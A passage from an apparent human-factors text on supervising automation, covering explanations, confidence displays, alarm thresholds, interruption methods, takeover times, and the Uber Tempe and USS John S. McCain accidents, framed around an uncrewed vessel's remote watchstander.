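They also took longer to work out what the system had decided and planned when the display showed its reasoning. In the first time budget example, the watchstander had 20 seconds to spare, and an explanation that took 25 seconds to read would have used up all of them. She might recover some of that time by deciding faster, but the designer can't assume she will. Van de Merwe and colleagues urge caution in time-critical uses. One solution is to show the action and its predicted result immediately and keep the reasons one click away. Another is to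 show the reasons earlier, while the system is still evaluating whether the vessel should turn.

### When an explanation makes wrong advice more acceptable

Showing operators a machine's reasoning should expose its errors, but it may also make its advice look better supported. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports an experiment in which 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles on each of 200 missions, using travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others could detect each vehicle. A program recommended one of the vehicles, but it was wrong a quarter of the time because it had left out something such as rain or miscalculated the effect. For half the missions, the display also showed how the program had calculated its scores, including any errors.

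With the fuller display, the students accepted more of the correct advice but rejected no more of the wrong advice. The experimenters used two measures from signal detection theory to separate the ability to tell good advice from bad ($d'$) from a general tendency to agree ($c$):

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

$H$ is the share of correct advice that people accept, $F$ is the share of wrong advice that they accept, and $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher $d'$ means people are better at telling correct advice from wrong advice, and a negative $c$ means they lean towards accepting advice. The fuller display raised $d'$, but it also lowered $c$, so people leaned further towards acceptance.

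Applying the same formulas to the average rates in Mercado's experiment gives a $d'$ of about 0.8 for the basic display, 1.6 with reasons, and 2.1 with both reasons and uncertainty. The values of $c$ are about −0.3, −0.3 and −0.2 respectively. With the added information, people became better at telling good advice from bad without becoming more inclined to agree.

The difference may come from how the errors appeared. Mercado's students got separate messages containing the information that made a plan wrong. In the 2024 experiment, if the program had overlooked rain, the rain symbol was missing from its graph, and students had to compare the graph with the map to notice. The graph also did arithmetic that the students would otherwise have done. They decided faster and reported less workload, which suggests that at least some of them read the scores without checking them.

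The same paper cites a worse result from a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, in which greater transparency made people less likely to reject wrong advice and worse at telling it from correct advice.

Fluent language could add to this problem. A designer might use a language model to turn the vessel's logs into a sentence such as "Turning to pass behind a slow coaster". If the steering software had turned because of a false radar echo, the watchstander could easily believe this false explanation. An explanation helps her check a decision only if it comes from the values that produced the decision and she can compare those values with another source. The display could show the radar track described as a "coaster" next to the camera image of the same patch of sea.

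### Reporting confidence

A machine can also report how likely its decision is to be right. This confidence is calibrated if it matches the actual success rate, so that decisions marked 90% are right nine times in ten. An engineer can check this by grouping decisions with the same stated confidence and counting the successes. If the machine marked 200 decisions as 90% and only 150 (75%) were right, it was overconfident by 15 percentage points.

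To be useful, the confidence figure has to be higher for good decisions than for bad ones, as well as calibrated. A vessel that is right three-quarters of the time could display "75%" next to every decision and be perfectly calibrated, but that wouldn't help the watchstander choose which decisions to check.

About half the students in the 2024 experiment saw a confidence label that met both conditions. "Highly confident" advice was right 90% of the time and "somewhat confident" advice 60%. The students knew these figures but did no better overall than the students without labels. When the label showed lower confidence, they rejected more of the wrong advice, but also more of the correct advice, and they took longer.

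The label was of limited use because there were only two plans. Advice that is right 60% of the time is still better than the alternative, so a student who found no specific error should have accepted it anyway. The label could have helped by prompting students to check the calculations more closely in doubtful cases, but there is no sign that it did, since the fuller display did not improve their use of the labels.

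In 2006, McGuirl and Sarter found a benefit in giving pilots a continually updated confidence reading from a system that advised on icing in flight. In their experiment, high-confidence advice was right 89% of the time and low-confidence advice only 25%, so a pilot could do well simply by rejecting all low-confidence advice. Some pilots said they did this, which meant they also rejected that advice when it was correct.

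Confidence readings therefore seem most useful when a low reading changes what the operator should do. On the uncrewed vessel, the designer could link low confidence to a precaution such as slowing down, or display what is in doubt. Unlike "60%", the message "Contact 7 may be two boats" gives the watchstander something to look for in the camera feed.

A confidence reading can do harm by being too high or too low. The students caught fewer of the program's mistakes when it was highly confident, so the operator would miss more of an overconfident machine's mistakes. An underconfident machine would waste her time and might teach her to ignore its low-confidence readings. A confidence estimate can also easily leave out the risk from objects the machine hasn't detected. If the radar fails to detect a kayak, the vessel may report high confidence in a course that runs straight over it.

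### Displaying uncertainty and limits

People misread probabilities even when the figures are accurate. Chen and colleagues point out that a rise from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, while the same change expressed as odds, from 19 to 1 up to 99 to 1, looks about fivefold. In both cases, the chance of failure falls from five in 100 to one in 100. Chen and colleagues recommend ranges or graphics over single numbers, along with training for operators, though they admit the evidence on the best format is far from clear. On the watchstander's chart, a shaded band could show where the coaster might be in 13 minutes, widening if the radar track were poor.

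They also advise military designers to present the chance of success instead of the chance of failure, because people tend to take bigger risks to avoid a loss. This advice is less convincing for a supervisor, whose job is to look for trouble. A display that always reads "97% success" does not direct her attention to the 3% chance of failure. Showing both figures would at least avoid emphasizing one outcome over the other.

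A machine can report its limits before it makes a decision. Rovira and colleagues tested a planning aid that used green, yellow and red to show how reliable each kind of input was, given factors such as the weather and the age of the information. When the work was demanding, people's performance dropped less with the colours than without them. The watchstander's vessel could mark its small-boat detection yellow when the swell rises, so she would know to watch the cameras more closely before anything went wrong.

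Designers can show too much at once. De Visser and colleagues put five kinds of evidence about risk and trustworthiness into one icon, using panels, colours and positions. Chen and colleagues objected that there were too many combinations to remember, and that two icons with different meanings could look nearly identical.

### Reporting a failure

When something breaks, an operator needs to know why it failed as well as what failed. In their second experiment, Skraaning and Jamieson compared different kinds of spoken messages from the plant's automation. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, crews reported better situation awareness when messages explained both what had failed and why, but not when they left out the reason. These were only self-ratings, but knowing the cause plausibly helps an operator work out what else is likely to stop working.

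Knowing where the machine gets its information helps in the same way. Bhaskara repeats an example from the researcher Lyons of a robot that locates emergencies by combining satellite images with data from ground sensors. If the operator knows this and learns that the ground sensors are compromised, she can tell that the locations the robot reports may be wrong, even if it has not reported a fault.

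The three SAT levels offer a reasonable outline for a failure message. "Radar fault" is a poor message because the watchstander has to work out the consequences herself while the vessel keeps moving. A better one would be "The radar antenna has stopped turning because its motor overheated. The vessel is now relying on cameras and will probably not detect small boats beyond half a mile. It is slowing to five knots." She could then judge whether five knots is slow enough. The designer also has to decide whether the message should interrupt her or wait, based on how much time she has to act.

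### What the machine needs to know about the operator

Lyons argued in 2013 that the machine also needs a model of its operator and should show her what that model contains. Bhaskara divides this idea into two parts. The first is a shared understanding of who is responsible for each task and how much autonomy the machine currently has. The second is the operator's mental, emotional and physical state. If the machine detects that she is tired or distressed, it could alert her, recommend that she let it do more, or take control if her condition threatens safety.

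The first part is easier to build. The vessel's software can record which screen the watchstander has open, whether she has acknowledged a message, and who last gave a helm order. It can display "You have the helm" or "Nobody has acknowledged this course change". If the display is wrong, she can see that and correct it. The robotic mule's display similarly showed the robot's estimate of what its human squad was doing.

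Measuring fatigue or overload is much less certain. The physiological sensors in Smith and colleagues' experiment predicted awareness too poorly to guide real-time intervention, and a machine that took control because of a false reading would create a new problem for an operator who was coping well. Research on Lyons's proposal was also scarce. Only one of the 17 experiments in the 2022 review based its display on his model, and it concerned automated driving.

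## When the machine should interrupt the operator

To help an operator, an alert has to take her attention away from something else, and the consequences can be serious. *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (McFarlane, 2002) describes a Northwest Airlines crew at Detroit who were partway through their preflight checklist when an air traffic controller called with new taxiing instructions. The crew never went back to the checklist, took off without setting the flaps and crashed.

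### Weighing an alert against its cost

Let $p$ be the probability of a hazard given what the sensors show, $B$ the harm that an alert would avert if the hazard is real, and $C$ the cost of interrupting the operator. The machine should alert her when

$$p \times B > C$$

$B$ is usually much smaller than the harm the hazard could do, because the operator might notice it unaided or fail to prevent it even with an alert. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a collision would do 10,000 units of harm and an alert raises the watchstander's chance of preventing it from 60% to 70%. The alert then averts 1,000 units of expected harm. If an interruption does 1 unit of harm, the vessel should alert her whenever the probability of a hazard is above one in 1,000. $B$ also shrinks as the time budget runs out, and an alert that comes too late for her to respond averts nothing.

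Engineers usually build this rule into an alarm as a threshold. In signal detection theory, a sensor reading $x$ counts as evidence of a hazard to the extent that it is more likely with a hazard than without one. If $p_0$ is the probability of a hazard before the reading, the rule above becomes

$$\frac{P(x \mid \text{hazard})}{P(x \mid \text{no hazard})} > \frac{1-p_0}{p_0} \times \frac{C}{B-C}$$

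The right-hand side is the best threshold, called beta. It is higher when hazards are rarer and lower when an alert averts more harm. With one hazard in 10,000 checks and the costs above, the threshold is about 10, so the vessel should sound the alarm for any reading that is at least ten times as likely when a hazard is present as when there is none. A lower threshold would catch more hazards but cause more false alarms, and reducing both kinds of error at once requires better sensors.

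### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose an alarm detects 99% of hazards and sounds falsely in only 1% of the checks where there is no hazard. That seems accurate, but if there is one hazard in every 10,000 checks, nearly all its alarms will be false. In a million checks there are 100 hazards, of which the alarm catches 99. It also sounds in 1% of the other 999,900 checks, which is 9,999 times. The share of alarms that are real is therefore

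$$\frac{99}{99 + 9{,}999} \approx 1\%$$

If the vessel runs a check every ten seconds, the watchstander will hear a false alarm about every 17 minutes and a real one about every 28 hours. Catching the 1% of hazards it misses would barely change this. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 10,000.

The vessel could instead wait for two positive checks in a row. If the errors were independent, false alarms would fall to one in 10,000 and the alarm would still catch 98% of hazards. But errors often aren't independent, since a wave that produces a false echo may still be there ten seconds later. Waiting for the second check also uses ten seconds of the time budget.

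Even the original alarm is worth sounding under the decision rule. A 1% chance of averting 1,000 units of harm averts about 10 units on average, and the interruption causes 1 unit of harm. This calculation assumes that the watchstander responds to the hundredth alarm as well as she did to the first.

### How false alarms change the operator's response

An alarm's mistakes can make an operator slower to act when it sounds, which researchers call a loss of compliance, or lead her to stop trusting it when it is silent, which they call a loss of reliance. One might expect false alarms to reduce only compliance and missed hazards to reduce only reliance.

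*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this on 32 students. The students kept a moving target centred with a joystick while watching a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. In 40 of the 80 trials, the gauge went outside its safe range and the student had to press a key. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 of these failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The last group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both imperfect alarms were therefore right in 60% of trials, and the experimenters told the students which kind of mistake to expect.

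When an alarm was real, students responded in 0.41 seconds on average with the perfect alarm, 0.37 with the miss-prone alarm and 1.69 with the false-alarm-prone alarm. Students with no alarm took 0.91 seconds in the equivalent trials, so the false-alarm-prone alarm seems to have been worse than none. Students who used it were also worse at telling failures from normal readings than students without an alarm. They accepted 93% of the real alarms and 35% of the false ones, which suggests that they were checking the gauge before they answered.

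False alarms also reduced reliance. Even before any alarm had sounded in a trial, these students kept the target centred less well than students with the perfect alarm, presumably because they kept glancing at the gauge. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, an earlier study by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, tracked people's eyes during simulated drone flights. As Dixon and colleagues describe the results, frequent false alarms drew people's gaze towards the gauges and away from their other tasks. Misses reduced reliance but did not reduce compliance.

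Each group had only eight students, one of whom the researchers excluded. The false-alarm group also heard 72 alarms while the miss group heard eight, so some of the harm may have come from the noise. The experiment treated a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, but a miss is worse when it means a collision. The result is a reason to count slower responses to later alarms as part of $C$, but not a reason for designers to prefer misses. A delay of 1.3 seconds hardly matters to a watchstander with 20 seconds to spare, though it could be decisive in a car. More than half of the alarms in the false-alarm group were real, so an alarm that is right 1% of the time might do far more harm.

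### Four ways to deliver an interruption

The decision rule does not specify how the message should reach the operator. McFarlane distinguished four methods in a report for the US Naval Research Laboratory, *Interruption of People in Human-Computer Interaction* (1997), and compared them by experiment in the 2002 paper. The paper's example is an operator who steers a drone while eight software agents look for information that might affect its mission. With immediate interruption, an agent that finds something makes the operator stop and deal with it. With negotiated interruption, the agent announces that it has a message, and the operator chooses whether and when to read it. With mediated interruption, another program decides when the operator is free enough to be interrupted. With scheduled interruption, messages arrive at fixed times, such as every 15 minutes.

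McFarlane's 36 participants played a video game in which they moved stretcher-bearers to catch diplomats jumping from an embassy. Each diplomat had to bounce three times at different places to survive. Eighty times in each four-and-a-half-minute trial, the computer also gave the participant a small puzzle that involved matching two figures by shape or colour. The puzzle covered the game, and the diplomats kept falling while it was hidden.

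| Method | How the puzzles arrived | Did best at | Did worst at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | At once | Prompt answers | Accurate answers; avoiding wrong key presses |
| Negotiated | A brief flash, then the participant chose when to switch | Saving diplomats | Prompt and complete answers (with scheduled) |
| Mediated | Usually when few diplomats were in the air | Complete answers (with immediate) | None of the main measures |
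| Scheduled | Every 25 seconds | Fewest switches between tasks | Saving diplomats |

McFarlane concluded that negotiation is the best choice overall, but that immediate interruption is best when small delays in handling the interruption matter. Seventeen participants preferred negotiation, but 18 preferred one of the other three methods.

The mediating program only counted diplomats on the screen, so a more sophisticated one might have done better. A mediator also gives the operator another thing to supervise, because she has to wonder what it is holding back.

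The game was a simplified model of a Navy job. On ships with the Aegis combat system, an identification supervisor tracks many aircraft and ships at once while superiors interrupt with questions. *The Scope and Importance of Human Interruption in Human–Computer Interaction Design* (McFarlane and Latorella, 2002) reports that Aegis operators typically received several alerts a minute through a tool that resembled an always-open email inbox. It also describes Latorella's experiment with airline pilots in a flight simulator, in which procedures were about 53% more likely to contain errors when air traffic control had interrupted them.

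Participants in the game lost little by leaving a puzzle for later, but a watchstander who puts off a collision alert may lose the vessel. Designers can choose the interruption method based on her time budget. In the earlier example, she had 120 seconds and needed 75 of them after an alarm, so the vessel could wait up to 45 seconds for her to finish a radio call before sounding the alarm. A kayak 100 metres ahead calls for an immediate alarm. A slow fall in oil pressure might leave an hour, which is enough for negotiation, and routine fuel reports can be scheduled.

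### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road away from any crosswalk. Uber's experimental driving system had been in control for 19 minutes, with one operator in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

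| Seconds before impact | How the system classified Herzberg | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched several times between vehicle and unknown object | Switched between nowhere and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
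| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors followed Herzberg the whole way, but the system never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It predicted that unknown objects would stay still and that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lanes. Its designers had not made it able to predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. As a result, it did not combine several seconds of measurements of her moving steadily across the road into a path.

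At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around the pedestrian. At 1.2 seconds, with the car travelling at 43 mph, that was no longer possible and the system registered an emergency. By design, it then took no action for one second, a delay Uber called "action suppression". The delay applied whenever avoiding a collision would take harder braking than Uber allowed the system to use routinely. It gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber told investigators it had worried that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres.

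The delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for the permitted braking to prevent the collision. Uber had designed the system to brake hard only if that could prevent a crash, not just to make one less severe, so the system sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually.

The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. In the last three minutes she looked down towards it 23 times. Her final glance began about 6 seconds before impact and ended about 1 second before. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

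The system sounded no warning when its sensors first detected Herzberg or when it registered an emergency. Its only alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. Macrae (2022) also found this when reanalyzing the case in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*. The operator had already looked up by then, so the alert cannot have been the reason she did.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and called her distraction a typical effect of complacency. It estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. It also faulted Uber for weak oversight and a lack of measures against complacency. Uber relied on the operator as its main safeguard in an emergency, but about five months before the crash it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and supervisors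 rarely reviewed video from the driver-facing camera.

### Whether the car could have warned her

In their account of the 2019 symposium, Baldini and colleagues say the car detected Herzberg five seconds before the operator did and "easily could have" alerted the operator. The five-second figure is about right. The car could at least sound an alert, since it had done so earlier on the same trip. About 19 minutes before the crash, it alerted the operator that the driving system was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later.

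Deciding when to sound the alert was harder. At 5.6 seconds the system had detected an object outside its path and classified it as a vehicle. That stretch of road carried 16,800 northbound vehicles a day, while a one-day count found 78 pedestrians and cyclists. An alert for every vehicle detected outside the system's path would have sounded almost constantly.

Uber could easily have had the system sound an alert 1.2 seconds before impact, when it registered the emergency. The risk of a false alarm is a reason to hesitate before braking hard, because the car behind may not stop in time, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold an alert. A false alert would only have made the operator look at the road, which was already her job. In this case, she looked up about 0.2 seconds after the system registered the emergency, so an alert then would probably have changed little.

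The Volvo's own collision warning would have come earlier. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, which assumed perfect sensors, the warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact and automatic braking began at 1.4 seconds. The braking alone prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber's system switched off both features whenever it was driving, because its radar and Volvo's could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Uber and Volvo solved these problems within nine months of the crash, so the warning could have been kept with some engineering work.

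Any alert much earlier than that would have had to report uncertainty, such as "Unidentified object ahead". Suppose the system had sounded an alert whenever an object on the road ahead changed classification three times. The alert would have sounded about 3.8 seconds before impact, just after the car came out of a curve and an attentive driver could have been expected to see Herzberg. If the operator had again taken three seconds to respond, she would have acted 0.8 seconds before impact, probably too late. To brake as early as Volvo's system, she would have needed to respond in 2.4 seconds.

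The number of false alarms depends on how often harmless objects also change classification, which the NTSB did not report. If we guess that the car met 300 other road users on each circuit of its 11.2-mile route, and that 1% of them would have triggered the alert, there would have been three false alarms per circuit. The operator had passed the same place about 23.5 minutes earlier, so she would have heard a false alarm roughly every eight minutes, or about 60 in an eight-hour shift. At 10%, she would have heard one every 47 seconds, and at 0.1%, one every 78 minutes.

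Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, so the middle estimate implies 150,000 false alarms for one fatal crash. If preventing a death is worth $10 million and the alert would have worked half the time, the expected benefit is about $33 per false alarm, which far outweighs the burden of a glance at the road. But one crash is too few to establish how often such crashes happen, and the calculation again depends on operators continuing to respond. Many would probably stop if they got about 60 false alarms a shift and almost no real ones.

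The system could have avoided most of these alarms by accounting for where the operator was looking. If she is watching the road, an alert averts little harm, so $B$ is small and the machine should stay quiet unless the evidence is strong. If she is looking at her phone, $B$ is much larger and weaker evidence is enough. This operator looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. If the alert had sounded only at those times, the middle estimate would have fallen to about one false alarm per circuit, and an attentive operator would have heard even fewer.

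Better software would have made many of these alerts unnecessary. After the crash, Uber changed its system to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changed and to account for people crossing outside crosswalks. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and began to brake more than 4 seconds before. The simulation was easier than handling a new emergency, because Uber already knew what had gone wrong. Uber also removed action suppression and reported no increase in false alarms, though by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop.

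Uber also installed a camera system that chimes when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. The system does not need to recognise anything on the road. If it had been in use with a three-second limit on the night of the crash, the chime during the operator's last glance away would have sounded only about three seconds before impact. But it would already have sounded several times in the previous three minutes, while she still had time to put the phone away.

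## How an operator stops a machine or takes over

An operator who has noticed trouble can stop the machine, override one of its actions or take full control. Each requires different knowledge, and an operator in a hurry can easily choose one she isn't ready for.

To stop the vessel, the watchstander only has to judge that carrying on is more dangerous than stopping. She can do this without a better plan or a correct idea of what is wrong, but she needs to have learned beforehand what the vessel does when it stops. The vessel has to drop its plan, reach a safe state without further help and confirm that it has done so. A stop can fail because the order arrives late or never, or because the watchstander has misunderstood what the button does. It can also work as designed and leave the vessel drifting in front of a ferry. Stop orders take time in software too. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier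 AI risk* (November 2026) that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

An override lets the operator refuse or replace one action while the machine carries on with everything else. Suppose the vessel is about to turn to starboard to avoid a coaster, and the watchstander refuses because she knows of a wreck on that side. She needs to know why the vessel planned to turn, because the coaster will still be in the way after she refuses. The vessel then has to find another way to avoid the coaster while still respecting her refusal. If it only cancels the turn, it may stay on a collision course that she has in effect approved. If it recalculates from the same data ten seconds later, it will probably propose the same turn again, and she may have to refuse it several times while the coaster gets closer.

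Taking full control requires the most knowledge. The watchstander needs to know the vessel's speed, heading and rudder angle, the depth of the water, the movements of other ships, and which controls now respond to her. The vessel has to release those controls together and stop sending its own commands to them. Otherwise, she may control the rudder but not the engines. She may also believe that the vessel is still avoiding traffic when it no longer is, or get every control she asked for but steer the wrong way because she doesn't yet understand the situation. If she is short of time, slowing the vessel is often a better first step than taking the helm.

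### Safe fallbacks

How a machine should stop depends on what kind of machine it is. A car can usually slow down and pull over, and it will stay where it is, but it may be in danger if it stops in a traffic lane.

A ship keeps moving after its operator orders it to slow down. The Transport Safety Investigation Bureau's *Collision between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), Singapore's official report, records that the destroyer's commanding officer ordered 10 knots when the ship was making about 18, and then 5 knots. About 100 seconds after the first order, it was still making nearly 12. The crew had slowed only one of the two propellers for much of that time, so the ship could have lost speed faster. Even a ship with no speed of its own drifts with the current, which was about 1.5 knots in the strait that morning, enough to carry a ship 460 metres in ten minutes. A ship also needs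 water flowing past its rudder to steer, so cutting the engines can leave it unable to avoid the next hazard.

An aeroplane can't stop in flight, because it needs forward speed to stay up. Its fallback has to be a flight path, such as a climb or a circle at a safe height, which it can follow only until its fuel runs out. A small drone with rotors can hover, but only until its battery runs out.

The same vessel may need several fallbacks. In open water, it could slow down, hold its position with its engines and show the lights for a vessel that can't manoeuvre normally. In a narrow channel, it might be safer to continue to a wider stretch first. The vessel must also be able to start a fallback without an order, for instance if it loses contact with the shore.

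A good fallback gives the operator more time to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) describes a car that prompts the driver to take over when it reaches a situation its automation can't handle, and slows down while it waits.

### How long drivers take to respond

Most of the evidence on takeover times comes from driving simulators. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants in total. Takeover time was the time from a takeover request or a critical event until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies reported 520 average times for different conditions, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and had a mean of 2.72 seconds.

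The range is wide partly because the tasks were different. In one experiment, people had to brake when they saw a conspicuous red stop sign, and they took 0.87 seconds on average. In the slowest experiment, they had a 60-second countdown and took nearly 20 seconds. Comparisons within a study are more informative because the researchers changed one thing at a time.

| Change in conditions | Average effect on takeover time |
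|---|---|
| Holding a device, such as a phone | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Reading or watching something hands-free | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Taking over for the second time, instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |
| An audible request, instead of only a visual one | 1.41 seconds faster |
| A longer time budget, instead of a shorter one | 1.35 seconds slower |

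The figures for closed eyes and audible requests each come from five or fewer studies. The effect of practice is a reason for caution about all the other figures, because a real driver may go months before having to manage a first takeover.

The unusual result in the last row reflects how people respond when they have no reason to hurry. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, tested this directly by asking 26 drivers to take over when nothing was wrong, while they were either monitoring the automation or reading a newspaper. According to Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds in a simulated car at 70 mph, which would cover about 60 to 800 metres. The readers were slower and varied more. The slowest driver could presumably have taken over faster in an emergency, so the 25.7 seconds only shows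 how long a non-urgent request can go unanswered.

Eriksson and Stanton also reviewed 25 earlier studies. Zhang and colleagues report that average takeover times in that review rose from 1.14 seconds with a three-second budget to 3.04 seconds with a seven-second budget. Liang and colleagues call the time left over the takeover buffer:

$$\text{buffer} = \text{time budget} - \text{takeover time}$$

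The buffer was therefore 1.86 seconds in the first case and 3.96 in the second. Drivers used about half of the extra four seconds by responding more slowly, leaving the other half for correcting mistakes. These averages come from different experiments, so the even split may be a coincidence.

A few people also take far longer than the rest to take over. Suppose takeover times follow a log-normal curve, which allows for such slow responses, with a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. One driver in 20 would then need more than 5.8 seconds, and one in 100 more than 8. Zhang and colleagues found that takeover times varied more in conditions where the average was longer (a correlation of 0.82), so a designer who expects slow responses should also expect less predictable ones.

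One pair of earlier reviewers thought that less than 7 seconds was too short for a fully distracted driver, and another group considered 10 seconds adequate. Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and found no agreement on a single figure. They favour time budgets that adapt to the driver and the situation, but their account of how budget, takeover time and performance are related is still a hypothesis. A longer budget is not always better, because a driver who sees nothing wrong may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it.

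Their review also includes 1,143 takeovers that four vehicle manufacturers reported. The average time was 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in Zhang's meta-analysis. Perhaps more of these drivers were watching the road, while many simulator participants were busy with something else. Neither figure applies to a watchstander ashore, who can't see over the bow and has to wait for a satellite link.

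### Touching the controls and understanding the situation

A driver can have both hands on the wheel before she knows why she needs to take over. Liang and colleagues cite two studies in which the time people took to get their hands and feet ready hardly varied between situations, possibly because the movement is a reflex. They therefore define takeover time as ending with the driver's first conscious input, which researchers usually identify as turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way.

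A driver can meet those thresholds without understanding the situation. A startled person can turn a wheel by 2 degrees in the wrong direction. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a driver with too little time to perceive and understand the scene may be forced into what they call "rush control", where she acts first and works out the situation afterwards, if she has time.

The 2.72 seconds in the meta-analysis is therefore not the time it takes to regain situation awareness. To measure that, experimenters could use SAGAT 2, 5, 10 or 20 seconds after a takeover request. A driver would have regained situation awareness when her answers were as good as those of someone who had been driving all along. The time would surely depend on the machine. The plant operators Bainbridge described allowed themselves at least a quarter of an hour, compared with the few seconds usual in driving experiments.

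A designer can allow for the gap between when an operator touches the controls and when she understands the situation. Suppose the watchstander can click "take the helm" in 3 seconds but needs 25 to understand the traffic. If the vessel stops avoiding collisions when she clicks, nobody is avoiding them for the next 22 seconds. The vessel could instead keep steering until she gives her first helm order, and clearly show that it is still in control. It could also slow down as soon as she clicks.

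### The USS John S. McCain collision

On 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain was overtaking a tanker in the Singapore Strait, according to the NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019). The ships collided after the destroyer's crew lost track of which console controlled the steering. The destroyer was not autonomous, and the handover was between two human stations a few feet apart, but the same problem could occur just as easily between a machine and its operator.

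At about 5:19 a.m., the commanding officer saw that the helmsman was having trouble steering and adjusting the throttles at once. Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* reports that the officer ordered the helmsman to keep steering and a second sailor to take over the throttles at the neighbouring console, the lee helm.

At about 5:20, the crew moved the port throttle to the lee helm, but not the starboard throttle. At 5:20:39, according to the trade magazine Professional Mariner, the steering also moved to the lee helm, which nobody had intended. The rudder had been 3 degrees to starboard to counter the current, and it returned to the centre. The ship began to turn to port, towards the tanker less than 0.3 nautical miles away.

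The helmsman reported a loss of steering at about 5:21. The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* shows that steering was available throughout, but from a console where nobody was using it.

The first step in the emergency procedure was to press a large red button, which would have returned the steering to the helm. The helmsman thought it would send the steering to a station at the stern. According to Soule's *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, the officer in charge of the watch skipped this step because she believed the system was already in backup manual mode. It had been, until the steering moved. The NTSB concluded that pressing the button would have restored control and probably avoided the collision.

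At about 5:22, the commanding officer ordered the ship to slow to 10 knots. The lee helmsman pulled back the port throttle. The two throttles were normally linked, so either one controlled both propellers, but the crew had accidentally unlinked them during the transfer. The lee helmsman therefore set the port propeller to 44 revolutions per minute while the starboard one stayed at 87. The uneven thrust made the ship turn to port faster. Nobody noticed for over a minute, although investigators who visited a similar destroyer could see the propeller displays from almost anywhere on the bridge.

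Starting at 5:23, steering control switched back and forth between the bridge and the stern for 26 seconds. While the stern station had control, the rudder swung 33 degrees to port. The Navy's official account is that the stern console was already set to that angle when it took over, while Singapore's official report attributes the swing to a steering test. The crew got the rudder over to starboard less than a minute before the collision. The tanker's bow struck the destroyer about two seconds before 5:24, killing ten sailors and injuring 48.

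The collision came 199 seconds after the steering moved. The crew had less time than that to prevent it, because the ship needed time to turn away. Pressing a button takes only a second or two. The crew spent almost all of the delay trying to understand the problem, and what they did in the meantime made the turn worse.

### Rules for handing over control

In computer-assisted mode, two people at different stations had to act before control of the steering could move between them. Backup manual mode removed that safeguard, so one person at any station could take control alone. Under the ship's written guidance, computer-assisted mode was the normal one, but the commanding officer preferred backup manual as more direct, and captains of other ships had expressed the same preference. A routine handover should need an offer and an explicit acceptance, with the first holder in control until the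 second accepts.

Requiring the station in control to approve a transfer would be dangerous in some emergencies. If fire drives the crew from a ship's bridge, nobody is left there to approve a transfer to the stern. A machine's operator may likewise have to take control from software that has stopped responding. An emergency takeover should work without that approval. It should use a separate control that no one could mistake for the routine one, and it should set off an alarm at the station that loses control.

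Each control also needs one holder, and everyone should be able to see who or what it is. On the McCain, a display reading "Steering: lee helm. Port throttle: lee helm. Starboard throttle: helm" would have described the actual problem, if it had appeared where the helmsman was already looking. A single line reading "McCain is in manual" would not have helped much. On the watchstander's screen, the holder might be "vessel", "you" or a colleague's name.

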